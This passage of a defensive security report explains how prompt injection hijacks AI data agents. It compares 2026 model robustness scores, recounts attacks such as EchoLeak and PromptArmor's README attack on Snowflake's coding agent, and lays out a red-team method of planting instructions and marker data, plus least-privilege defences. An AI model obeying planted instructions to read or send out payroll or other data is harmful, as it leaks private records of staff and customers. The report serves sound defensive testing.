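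Other models from the same generation are weaker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol also scores 99.99% against direct attacks, but fails against about one in 35 indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, a company running its agent on Sol should expect about 14 times as many failures as with Astra. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had already described the same gap between direct and indirect attacks. A buyer who sees "99.99%" in a product description should ask which kind of attack it refers to.

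OpenAI's test attacks come from GPT-Red, a language model that the company trained to break other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer reveal much. OpenAI has also dropped two of its own older injection tests for the same reason. A stronger attacker makes for a better test, but OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models. Astra has therefore been trained against attacks of this style, and an attacker using different methods might succeed more often than the score suggests.

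Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks for testing AI systems. On tests of coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the model's system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. An adaptive attacker changes the attack based on earlier results, so this is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Because the tasks involved code, the results may be a poor guide to how the model would treat a sentence in a delivery note.

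These models already have successors, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, both from November 2026. A company should retest its agent whenever the model version changes, even if the new model is better at everything else.

### What happens when the attacker can try again

OpenAI's 99.79% is an average over individual queries. It applies to an attacker who gets one attempt, but many attackers can make more. The retailer's supplier, for example, sends a note with every delivery and can check the portal the next day to see what effect it had.

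OpenAI uses a stricter score in its tests of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model into giving harmful help. If the attacker gets ten attempts, the model passes only if it resists all ten. This measure is much more useful than the average for a data agent that reads text from the public.

Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much an attack's success rate can rise with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that an attack on the model in a graphical computer interface worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards.

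The attacker's success rate rose much more slowly over repeated attempts than it would have if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. In that case, the attacker would have passed 78% by the eighth attempt and been practically certain to succeed by the 200th. Presumably the attack succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and kept failing in others however often the attacker tried. A company therefore can't work out its risk from a single-attempt rate alone, because it doesn't know which kind of scenario its own agent resembles.

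### Evidence from real attacks

Laboratory rates measure how often an agent follows hostile instructions it reads, not how often criminals plant such instructions or succeed in stealing data with them.

The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed that indirect injection could work against a major commercial product. According to Cross, an attacker could use it to steal data without any action by the user. This doesn't establish that anyone lost data that way. Cross also reports that IBM puts the average cost of a prompt-injection breach at $5.89 million. If that figure is right, such breaches have happened, but an average cost is not a measure of how common they are.

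The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 is a less clear case than it seems. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's report on Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

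"Hijacking" could mean that the thieves planted text for the tool to read, or equally that they took over an employee's account and used the tool as that employee. These descriptions don't make clear which happened, or exactly what the tool did for the thieves. The case shows that criminals will use a company's internal AI tools against it, but it hasn't been established as prompt injection.

As in the Supabase case, the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because companies are bound to miss some attacks and nobody knows how many.

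### Testing a company's own agent

Published rates come from agents with different tools, permissions and data. A company can measure its own agent, but should do so in a copy of the warehouse, because a successful attack on the production warehouse would be a real leak. Wang and colleagues took the same precaution by running the open-source agents on benchmark databases in isolated environments.

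The copy needs the same table names, permissions, tools and outgoing connections as the original, since these determine what a hijacked agent can do. The data in the tables can be made up. The retailer's testers would give the test agent the same roles as the real one, fill `hr.payroll` with fictional staff, and connect a copy of the nightly job to a dummy supplier portal.

The testers would then add marker data to every table that the agent shouldn't need. A marker is a harmless value that appears nowhere else, such as an employee called Orla Quenby-Marsh with a salary of £41,873.26. If they use different markers in each table and change them between runs, they can tell which table a marker on the dummy portal came from and which attack moved it.

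Next, the testers plant instructions wherever an outsider could write. For the retailer, that means the delivery notes. They should vary the wording and the table that the attacker wants, and some versions should use the real names of the model and the user, as in the banking study. A tester then asks the agent an ordinary question about deliveries and records three outcomes separately:

- **Reading:** the query log shows that the agent read a table the question didn't require.
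- **Staging:** data from that table appears somewhere the agent can write, such as the shared dataset.
- **Sending:** the data appears somewhere the attacker can read, such as the dummy portal.

Searching for the exact markers will find most copies but not all, because an attacker can ask the agent to encode the data, round the salaries or split a name across several fields. The testers should therefore also compare the query log with what the agent wrote.

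Some runs should contain no planted text. These show whether the agent sometimes reads payroll for innocent reasons, which would otherwise look like a successful attack. They also show whether the agent can answer the question at all, a check that would have exposed the problem with DataInterpreter straight away.

A language model can respond differently to the same text, so testers need to run each attack several times. Each run should start with a new session and a fresh copy of the data. Otherwise, testers could mistake a table left over from one successful attack for a success in the next run. They also need to try many different attacks rather than only repeat one, because a model that ignores a particular sentence once will probably ignore it again.

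After running the fixed attacks, the company should have a person or another language model try to improve on them by seeing what the agent did and rewriting the planted text. The company can then report in how many scenarios the agent followed the planted instructions within one attempt, ten attempts and a hundred. It should repeat the whole test when it changes the model, adds a tool or grants the agent a new role.

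Testers can directly check the parts of the system that don't depend on the model. They can put a table of markers in the shared dataset by hand and see whether the nightly job publishes it. They can also log in as the agent and try to query payroll. The NCSC recommends this kind of worst-case check, and the results are the same every time, so a few runs are enough.

### How much a clean test proves

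If n attacks are independent and each has chance p of succeeding, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. This outcome would be very unlikely if p were large, so testers who see no successes can rule out large values of p.

The usual convention is to rule out any compliance rate p that would give a clean test, with no planted instructions followed in n attempts, less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is called the 95% upper bound, and it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. It is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

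The 0% for planted SQL on Databricks comes from 25 tests with no successes, which gives a bound of 3/25, or 12%, so such attacks could still succeed roughly one time in nine. With 600 tests, the bound is 0.5% if none succeed and about 0.8% if one does.

The calculation also works for each stage of an attack, where the upper bound can be much higher than for the attack as a whole. If the retailer runs 600 tests in which the agent reads payroll 12 times, stages the data 4 times and never sends it, the rate for sending is below 0.5%. But the nightly job had only four chances to publish anything, and no failures in four chances leaves an upper bound of 53%, so the job might publish half of what reaches it. The retailer could test the job directly in an afternoon by putting marker tables into the dataset by hand.

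Attempts in real tests are rarely independent, which makes the bound too low. The Trajectory Labs test had no successes in 720 attempts, which gives a bound of about 0.4%, but it used only 72 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides closer to 72 independent results, and the bound is about 4%. The results also pool three models, so the evidence about any one of them is weaker still. The bound covers only attacks like those in the test, and a new kind of attack may have a very different success rate.

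An agent that rarely follows planted instructions can still be hijacked if it reads them often enough. The chance of at least one hijack in m exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^m, where an exposure is a session in which the agent reads an attacker's instructions and p is the chance of a hijack per exposure. At 0.5% per exposure, 1,000 exposures give a 99.3% chance of at least one hijack and an average of five. At 0.21%, the failure rate OpenAI reports for Astra, the chance is still 88%. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, the chance reaches 95% after 100 exposures.

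Most companies won't see 1,000 exposures in a week, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. But a planted comment stays in the table until someone deletes it, and the agent may reread it each time someone asks about that table. These readings are not independent, so 1,000 readings of one clumsy comment are less dangerous than 1,000 different attacks. The calculation is most realistic for tables that many strangers can write to, such as support tickets or product reviews.

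A company that relied on the model alone would need a lot of testing. To keep the chance of any hijack in 1,000 exposures below 5%, the attack success rate would have to be about 0.005% or less. To demonstrate that, the company would need around 58,000 independent tests without a successful attack, and it would have to repeat them for the next version of the model. By contrast, if the cloud service rejects a payroll query from the agent's account, the agent can't read that table under those permissions, however convincing the planted text is.

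## Listing the data a hijacked agent could read

An administrator can make three lists to find out how much data a hijacked agent could read and how much of it the agent needs for its work. The granted tables (G) are those the agent has permission to read, the used tables (U) are those its logs show it has read, and the needed tables (N) are those its task requires.

The retailer's agent may read every table in the warehouse, so G contains 1,200 tables. Over the past 90 days it read 85 of them. The 60 tables it needs to summarise deliveries are all among those 85. The agent can read 1,200 − 85 = 1,115 tables that it didn't read in that period. It also read 25 tables it didn't need, such as old copies of the delivery tables.

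A hijacked agent can read anything in G but nothing outside it, because planted text can change which queries the agent sends but not which ones BigQuery accepts. U doesn't limit what the agent can read, since it can query payroll even if it never has before. But U is useful for detection, because a query on any of the other 1,115 tables would be new behaviour. The 60 tables in N, which include every supplier's delivery notes, would stay exposed even under the tightest workable permissions, because the agent can't work without them.

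### How much access goes unused

Researchers and security companies have measured similar gaps in real systems. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) compared the permissions configured for 789 open-source applications with those their code required. The applications were written for AWS Lambda, which runs small programs on demand. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% had more than they needed.

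In total, the developers had granted 538,390 permissions where 1,896 would have been enough. Wildcards inflate that ratio because a single `*` can stand for every action AWS offers. The median therefore better represents a typical application. Resource wildcards are closer to the retailer's mistake. In 354 of the applications (45%), the developers had granted at least one permission on every resource in the account.

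Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million users of business applications, who used less than 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Oso sells authorisation software, but it took these figures from production systems, not a survey. It counts a permission as used if someone performs that action on at least one resource of that type. By that measure, the retailer's agent uses 100% of its permission to read tables, although it reads only 85 of 1,200, or 7%. Oso's finding that workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data is a closer comparison with that 7%.

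Tenable, another security vendor, found in its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) that AWS's AI services could take on roles with seriously excessive permissions in 18% of organisations. That figure counts organisations with at least one such role, so it doesn't measure how much data each role exposes. None of these studies compares the tables that data agents can read with those they do read, so a company has to make that comparison itself.

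### Finding every identity the agent can use

The retailer's agent runs all its queries through one service account. If an agent runs under its users' accounts instead, G differs by user, and the worst case is a hijack while the user with the widest access is asking a question. The reviewer should also list any credentials stored in the agent's other tools, such as a connector to a second database.

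Some accounts can borrow another account's permissions, which Google calls impersonation. For example, an account with the permission `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` on a service account can create access tokens for that service account and use them to do anything it is allowed to do. Google's Policy Analyzer, a tool for searching permission grants, has an option to look for such access. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Analyzer for allow policies*, the option is available only through the API and the command line. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists it as off by default.

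An account can also receive roles through a group. To see those roles in Policy Analyzer, the reviewer needs a separate permission to read group membership in Google Workspace, according to Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies*. An administrator with full control of the warehouse may not have this permission.

The company may also have agents that its security team does not know about. *AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale* (Kale, 2026) describes an audit of a large enterprise that found unauthorised AI-building tools holding credentials for production databases. Kale recommends giving all agent accounts a common prefix or label so that staff can find them in the logs.

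Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), based on thousands of organisations, found that the share of Google Cloud service accounts with keys more than three years old rose from about 17% in 2023 to 29% in 2026. The people who created those keys may have left, so it's better to start from the provider's list of accounts and keys than to rely on staff's memory.

### Listing the tables it may read

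To find G on Google Cloud, the reviewer can use Policy Analyzer to list the resources where the agent's account has the `bigquery.tables.getData` permission. The search should cover the whole organisation, because the tool examines only the policies attached to the chosen starting point and to everything below it. A search of one project would miss a role granted on the folder or organisation above.

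The retailer's administrator granted the role on the project, so the basic result would only name the project. The resource expansion option lists what the project contains, but an ordinary search stops at 1,000 resources per project, so the retailer's list could leave out 200 or more tables, possibly including payroll. A long-running search raises the limit to 100,000.

Policy Analyzer doesn't account for deny policies, so its list may include tables that the agent can't read. It also doesn't account for Cloud Storage's older access control lists, so it can miss files that the agent can read. If a grant depends on a condition that the tool can't evaluate, it marks the result `CONDITIONAL`, and the reviewer should treat that table as readable until someone has checked.

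BigQuery's built-in view of a table's permissions looks simpler, but it lists only permissions set explicitly on BigQuery objects, not inherited ones, according to Google Cloud's *OBJECT_PRIVILEGES view*. The view would show no entry for the retailer's agent on `hr.payroll`, even though the agent can read the whole table.

Snowflake's `OBJECT_PRIVILEGES` view has one row for each privilege granted on each object. Snowflake grants privileges to roles, and one role can inherit from another, so the reviewer has to check the agent's role and every role it inherits from, directly or indirectly. In Databricks, the `table_privileges` view lists grants on tables. AWS offers IAM Access Analyzer for checking deployed policies, but databases such as Amazon Redshift and Azure SQL also have their own grants, so cloud policies alone don't give a complete list on AWS or Azure.

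### Extracting the tables it has read

BigQuery keeps a history of jobs, which include queries, exports and copies. This query would list the tables that the retailer's agent read in the past 90 days:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT t.project_id, t.dataset_id, t.table_id
FROM `region-eu`.INFORMATION_SCHEMA.JOBS,
  UNNEST(referenced_tables) AS t
WHERE creation_time >=
    TIMESTAMP_SUB(CURRENT_TIMESTAMP(), INTERVAL 90 DAY)
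  AND user_email = 'delivery-agent@shop.iam.gserviceaccount.com';
```

According to Google Cloud's *JOBS view*, the job history goes back 180 days and each query covers one project and region, so the reviewer has to repeat the query wherever the agent runs jobs. The `referenced_tables` column is empty when BigQuery answers from its cache, but this rarely matters because the earlier query that filled the cache usually has its own entry. The column is also empty for exports and copies, which is a more serious gap when searching for stolen data.

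Software can also read a table without running a query, through `tabledata.list` or the Storage Read API. The audit logs record these reads too, including how each one happened and which columns it involved. They also record the source table of an export or copy.

If the agent runs under an employee's account, `user_email` contains that employee's address, and the result mixes the agent's queries with the employee's own. The agent's software can attach a label to every job it sends so that the reviewer can tell the two sets of queries apart. The model shouldn't control the label, because a hijacked agent could then leave it off.

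Snowflake's `ACCESS_HISTORY` view and Databricks' `table_lineage` system table also record which tables queries read, and both go back about a year. Kale suggests AWS CloudTrail and Azure Activity Log for tracking the use of cloud credentials. Those logs mainly record requests to the cloud service, so the reviewer needs the database's own query or audit log to find out which tables a query read.

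### Writing down what the task requires

Logs can't show which data an agent needs (N), because an agent may read a table that it doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests with 544 scenarios in which agents could choose between tools with different levels of access. Six of the 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. If a hijack has already happened, the data recorded as read by the agent (U) also includes whatever the attacker read.

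N should come from a list of the questions the agent is supposed to answer. An analyst can work out which tables each answer depends on, and the owners of those tables can confirm that the agent should have access to them. The analyst can then compare N with U and ask about every difference. For the retailer, this means investigating 25 tables instead of 1,200.

**Yearly reports.** Suppose the agent also compiled a supplier review each January, using a table of contract terms. In December, neither the 90-day log nor BigQuery's 180-day history would include the last run. N would be 61, with the contract table outside U. An administrator who removed access to everything outside U would break the review and not find out until January. The retailer can avoid this by asking staff about yearly work and by keeping its own copy of the logs for more than 12 months.

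**New tables.** If staff add 30 tables next quarter, the agent's role on the project will cover them without any change to its permissions. G will grow to 1,230, and the number of tables the agent hasn't used will grow to 1,145. Datasets can have the same problem. By default, BigQuery lets everyone with Viewer access to a project read each new dataset in it, according to Google Cloud's *Basic roles and permissions*.

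Providers can also change what a role includes. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe how, in December 2021, AWS mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a role it had meant to limit to metadata. The reviewer should therefore list G again at regular intervals and whenever someone edits the agent's roles.

An agent might open a customer table once because it misunderstood a question. If the reviewer leaves that table in U, the list used to judge what is normal, a later theft from it won't look like new behaviour. It's better to remove the table from U and keep the original log as evidence.

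### How an agent finds unfamiliar tables

The retailer's agent found `hr.payroll` by its name in a list of tables. It could also have found a table called `hr.t_0417` if one of its columns had the description "monthly salary after tax". Companies write these descriptions and collect them in data catalogues so that analysts and agents can find the right table. The same descriptions can help a hijacked agent find sensitive data, so a cryptic table name offers little protection.

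Wang and colleagues found that attacks often failed when they hid false facts in descriptions and other metadata, because agents didn't reliably read those fields during ordinary analysis. But an attacker can plant an instruction to read them.

Metadata can be sensitive even if the agent never opens the table. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that table and column names reveal what an organisation records about people. For example, a column called `disciplinary_warning_date` shows an outsider that the organisation records disciplinary warnings, even if they haven't seen any rows.

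BigQuery has separate permissions for listing tables (`bigquery.tables.list`), seeing a table's details (`bigquery.tables.get`) and reading its rows (`bigquery.tables.getData`), so an agent can see that a payroll table exists without being able to read it. Google Cloud's *BigQuery IAM roles and permissions* explains that an agent with the Data Viewer role on a whole project can see and read the project's tables and list all its datasets. The reviewer should record which tables the agent can see as well as which it can read.

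### Data the agent can reach indirectly

A search for direct grants won't find everything in G, and a reviewer who checks only the users' permissions will miss any other data a shared service account can read.

The agent may also be able to read data through views, because an authorised view in BigQuery can read a table that the person querying the view cannot. For example, a view might show only the names and shops of current staff from a table that also includes their pay. Google Cloud's *BigQuery threat model report* (2026) warns that a view can reveal too much if its author leaves out a filter that protects the original table. The reviewer therefore has to read the SQL of every view the agent can query and include in G the data each view reveals.

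In the forum post *INFORMATION_SCHEMA.JOBS view does not show referenced_tables for views*, a BigQuery user reported that the job history names the tables underneath a view but not the view itself. If a table appears in U but not in the reviewer's list for G, the agent has probably reached it through a view or has since lost its permission. The reviewer should find out which before relying on the list.

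Companies can also link datasets from other projects. BigQuery doesn't support access controls on individual tables inside a linked dataset, according to Google Cloud's *Control access to resources with IAM*. An agent that can read one table in a linked dataset can therefore usually read all of them, including any that the other project's owner adds later. Queries can also read files outside the warehouse, so those files belong in the review.

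The hardest cases to find involve other programs that act on what the agent writes. Suppose the retailer cut the agent's access back to its 60 tables, but also had a program that emailed each supplier a monthly statement. The program takes a supplier number and an email address from a table the agent fills, then uses its own account to look up the supplier's bank details. A hijacked agent couldn't read those details, but it could enter a competitor's supplier number beside the attacker's email address, and the program would send the competitor's bank details to the attacker.

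Google Cloud gives examples of confused-deputy abuse in which a change in BigQuery triggers a function that has broader permissions. Searching the agent's own permissions would never reveal what that function can read. The reviewer has to start from each place the agent can write, find every program that reads from there, and check what those programs can read.

Such a program gives the agent access to more data only if the agent's output affects what the program looks up. The retailer's nightly publishing job always copies the same dataset, so it doesn't give the agent access to more tables.

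### Combining permitted totals

Some companies let an agent see totals but not the individual records behind them. The totals can still reveal a record. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a tax database has a region called North with only one taxpayer. An attacker asks for the total tax across all regions, then for the total without North. With invented figures, the subtraction might look like this:

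| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Total tax, all regions | £9,412,600 |
| Total tax, all regions except North | £9,371,150 |
| Difference | £41,450 |

The difference is what the only taxpayer in North paid. An administrator might try to prevent this by refusing any total that covers fewer than, say, ten people. That would block a direct query for North's total, but not these two queries, because each covers thousands of taxpayers. If North had two taxpayers, either of them could subtract their own payment from the difference and learn what the other paid.

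An attacker can also work out one person's pay without excluding a region, by comparing company totals from different months. If a company's monthly pay total rises from £1,204,000 to £1,207,450 after one person joins, and nobody else's pay has changed, the new employee earns £3,450 a month. Someone could ask for the two totals a month apart, in separate sessions.

An attacker could plant an instruction that makes the agent run both queries and subtract the results. Lahjouji and Colaco identify this kind of leak, and leaks that build up across sessions, as the privacy risks that data agents are least protected against.

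The reviewer should therefore treat a table as at least partly readable if the agent can request totals from it for groups it chooses. For example, if the retailer removed the agent's access to payroll but left a view of total pay by shop, the reviewer would need to check whether any shop has only one employee and how the totals change when someone joins or leaves.

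## Narrowing the agent's permissions

Suppose the retailer's administrator removes the agent's role on the whole project and grants the role again only on the datasets that contain the 85 tables the agent has used. These datasets hold 110 tables, so the number of readable tables that the agent hasn't used falls from 1,115 to 25. Payroll is in another dataset, so the agent can no longer read it.

### Datasets or single tables

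In its threat model for BigQuery, Google Cloud recommends granting access at the most granular level the work requires, such as specific tables. The retailer's agent needs 60 tables, so table-level grants would take away another 50. The agent hasn't used 25 of those and has read the other 25 without needing them.

Granting access to individual tables takes upkeep, because somebody has to add each new table by hand. A grant on a dataset covers new tables automatically, but that could include a table a colleague saves there by mistake, such as a list of drivers' home addresses. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent its own dataset and restrict who can add tables to it.

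It's better to start with a narrow grant and deal with the complaints when queries fail. If the grant is too broad, every query succeeds and nobody notices the excess permissions.

Some products make a narrow grant harder to notice. Under a change Snowflake planned for 2 September 2026, a Cortex Agent no longer rejects a request when the user's role lacks access to some of the agent's tools. It continues with the remaining tools and attaches a warning for each missing one. A user who ignores the warnings may mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

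Administrators can undo the work of narrowing an agent's permissions by following the setup instructions for ready-made connectors, which often call for too much authority. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, examined the public code of 254 MCP servers for SQL databases. In 81.5% of them, the setup instructions called for more authority than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers called for root, superuser or all privileges, though 31 of those servers contained only commands to read and insert rows.

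The researchers also built a program that blocks any query above a server's assigned permission level (read-only, write or administration). It stopped an analytics server from deleting a table, but it reduced median throughput by 13.6%. Like other read-only limits, it would not have protected the retailer's payroll.

### Whose permissions should apply

Suppose a buyer at the retailer uses the agent. The agent may read 110 tables and the buyer 300, and 70 tables are on both lists. The choice of identity then determines what a hijack during the buyer's session can reach:

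| Queries run under | Tables within reach | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The original shared service account | 1,200 | The buyer can see data that their own account can't open |
| The agent's own identity | 110 | 40 of these are closed to the buyer's own account |
| The buyer's identity | 300 | 230 of these are outside the agent's job |
| Both must allow the query | 70 | The agent loses 40 of its tables in this session |

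**A shared service account** needs enough access for every program that uses it, so nobody can narrow it to suit one agent. It can also bypass restrictions a company has placed on its users. In the forum thread *BigQuery table in Gemini Enterprise is fully accessible despite no access permissions*, a commenter explains that the test user's limits didn't apply because Gemini read the table through a service account. No error appears when this happens, so to find the problem, someone has to sign in as a user with little access and ask for a table that user shouldn't see.

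**Giving each agent its own identity** solves the sharing problem. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes identities that agents don't share by default. No other account can impersonate them, and developers can't create long-lived keys for them. An administrator can also add a Principal Access Boundary, which limits the resources an agent can reach even if its other permissions allow more. Databricks creates a separate account, called a service principal, for each app that hosts an agent.

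These identities need maintenance. On Google Cloud, a replacement agent gets a new identity even if its name and code are the same, so it fails until someone grants its roles again. The deleted agent's grants stay in the policies until someone removes them. The larger drawback is that the buyer can use the agent to read 40 tables that are otherwise closed to them, and that access may matter more to the company than a hijack.

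Using **the user's identity**, as BigQuery's agent does, prevents that. Microsoft describes a customer's system that runs Databricks Genie queries as the signed-in user, through the on-behalf-of feature of Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID.

Used alone, however, this choice raises the number of tables the agent can reach in the example from 110 to 300. Companies give people broad access partly because people use little of it, but a hijacked agent can query all of it within minutes. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *When your Snowflake AI agent can query everything you can query* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Cortex Code, Snowflake's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a code repository's README file made the agent run a malicious script. The script copied out tables and then deleted them, using Snowflake credentials that the agent had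 stored. Snowflake has fixed the flaw, but the harm such a script can do still depends on what the user's role allows.

This arrangement can also fail silently. Databricks' *Authentication for agents* warns that if the user's token doesn't reach the agent, a standard function falls back to the app's service principal without raising an error. The answers look normal, but the queries run with the app's permissions. Databricks suggests adding a temporary tool that reports the account in use, and testing with a second user to confirm that each request gets its own identity.

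**Requiring both the agent's and the user's permissions** is the best choice where the platform supports it. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*, an agent has the user's full privileges by default, but an administrator can set a ceiling on them. The agent can then do only what both the ceiling and the user's roles allow. The ceiling can list the databases that the company has approved for AI use, and it can't change during a session.

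Snowflake's ceiling has several gaps that an administrator should test:

- It applies only when Snowflake recognises that an agent is active. An outside agent that connects with an ordinary key or access token may not count as one.
- A policy set for one user replaces the policy for the whole account. If the user's policy leaves out the ceiling, that user's agents have none.
- Blocking a role doesn't remove privileges that the user's main role inherits from it.

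In the worst case, all 40 tables that the agent loses in the buyer's sessions are among the 60 it needs, so it has only 20 of those left. The retailer would then have to give buyers more access or accept that buyers can't use this agent for every question.

### Hiding rows and columns

An agent may need only part of a table. The main ways for administrators to protect the rest are to restrict the rows the agent's account can see, mask columns such as bank details, or create a view with only the fields the agent needs. The retailer could give its agent a view of delivery notes without prices, so that a hijack would reveal competitors' quantities but not their prices.

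Narrowing the agent's permissions makes it less capable. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a transformation strong enough to protect data can also break the task. If the retailer limited each session to one supplier's rows, the agent could no longer compare suppliers.

Row restrictions are also harder to notice than table restrictions, because a query on a filtered table usually returns fewer rows without explanation, while a query on a forbidden table returns an error. If the agent can read data for only two of the company's three warehouses, it may report 8,000 cartons as the company's total when the true figure is 12,000. The agent's software should therefore state in each answer which rows the account can read.

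Google Cloud's threat model includes the risk that a row-level policy is so complex that an error in its logic gives broader access than the policy's author intended. Google Cloud recommends code review and thorough testing, as for any other program. Row filters that depend on the user also need the user's identity. Databricks enforces these filters automatically when the agent runs as the person asking, but if the agent uses a shared service principal, every user gets the same view.

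Instructing the model to respect permissions is no substitute for narrowing them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) puts a role's permissions into the prompt and requires the model to write a permitted query or refuse. This tests whether a model obeys a policy, but it doesn't change the database, so a forbidden query would still run if the account had permission.

### Fixed queries instead of free SQL

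The retailer's agent does much the same work each morning, so it may not need to write SQL at all. A programmer could give it a tool that runs one query and accepts only a date:

```sql
SELECT supplier_id, note_text
FROM deliveries.notes
WHERE delivered_on = @day;
```

Planted text could change the date but not the table. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) states the general principle that an agent can't call a tool outside its available actions, however an attacker words the injection. Limiting those actions is a much stronger protection than relying on the model to refuse.

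If the query also accepted a supplier number from the model, a planted note could still trick the model into entering a competitor's number. The surrounding software should instead fill in such values from the user's session.

BigQuery's verified queries make a data agent's answers more reliable, but they don't restrict what a hijacked agent can query. According to Google Cloud's *Create data agents*, the agent runs a verified query exactly as written when it fits the user's question, though it can insert values such as a region or product. When no verified query fits, the agent writes its own SQL, using the verified queries as examples.

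To restrict the agent effectively, the retailer must remove the free-form SQL tool and also stop the agent's account from reading the tables directly. In Snowflake, a stored procedure can run with its owner's rights, so an agent can have permission to run the procedure but not to read the table behind it. The read-only limit in Snowflake's ceiling for agents doesn't apply to what such a procedure does, so whoever writes the procedure must make sure it performs only one narrow operation.

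Fixed queries take programmers time to write, and they don't answer questions the programmers didn't foresee. They can also produce wrong answers if the model uses the nearest available query when none quite fits the question. They suit a delivery summary much better than an analyst's work.

### Permissions for a single task

A company can also issue permissions that last for one task, which is a middle option between fixed queries and permanent access. When the warehouse manager asks for a summary of the latest deliveries, software can work out which tables that requires and issue a credential for those alone. It must do this before the agent reads any notes. Otherwise, the planted paragraph about pay records can influence which tables the credential covers, and payroll may be included.

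Making an agent's credentials expire quickly adds little protection on its own. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman proposes a broker that issues credentials as an agent needs them, such as an AWS token that can only read monitoring data and lasts 60 seconds. In Hartman's example, a hijacked agent can't move on to the database because it doesn't yet hold a credential for it, but the agent could request one as it would in normal work and copy the payroll data within seconds. To prevent this, the broker has to refuse requests outside the agent's task. The short lifetime mainly helps if a thief copies the token and tries to use it elsewhere. Hartman reports no measurements of the proposed broker.

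In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how much limited credentials restrict a model that has already followed planted text. The experiment used five small models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each time a model chose an action, Hagverdiyev saved the request and resubmitted it under different credentials. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. A broad credential allowed 1,649 of them, while credentials limited to the task allowed none and didn't block any permitted request.

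Hagverdiyev notes that zero is what a correctly enforced limit should produce. But a researcher had written each scope by hand, and a company would need to get the scope from a sentence typed by a user. Other systems try different ways of doing this:

- Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use hand-written policies that state the purposes for which each tool may run and where sensitive values may come from. A payment can't go to a recipient who appears only in untrusted text. Each approved call gets a signed token, which in their banking example covers one payment within 30 seconds.
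- *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) extracts a plan from the user's request alone and blocks tools that the plan leaves out.
- Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, have each service work out from the task's text which calls to expect. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank accepts a payment of $100 and refuses one of $101.
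- *aiAuthZ* (2026) checks calls against a strict list of permitted ones at a gateway outside the agent's machine.

| Test | Attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-4o | Success fell from 45.63% to 5.09% | 3.1 points fewer completed |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, GPT-5.4 | Success fell from 33.23% to 0% | 7.2 points fewer completed |
| *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* | Success fell by about 93% | At least 15% needed a tool missing from the plan |
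| Sharma and colleagues | All 634 off-task calls blocked | 29 of 100 needed the user's approval |
| *aiAuthZ*, two 2026 models | 0% with or without the gateway | Completion fell from 100% to 80% |

The models in the last row already resisted the attack, so the gateway had nothing to prevent, and it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test had only 20 cases per condition. *Least-Privilege Auditing* has a similar problem, because its 93% comes from replaying an older agent's behaviour. In a small trial with a live agent and no defence, the agent followed the planted text in none of 20 runs.

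Task permissions may still be useful for newer models despite these results. The attacks came from fixed benchmarks, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave adaptive attackers for future work. A well-chosen scope would still reject the payroll query after repeated attempts, but these tests don't show how often software will choose the scope well.

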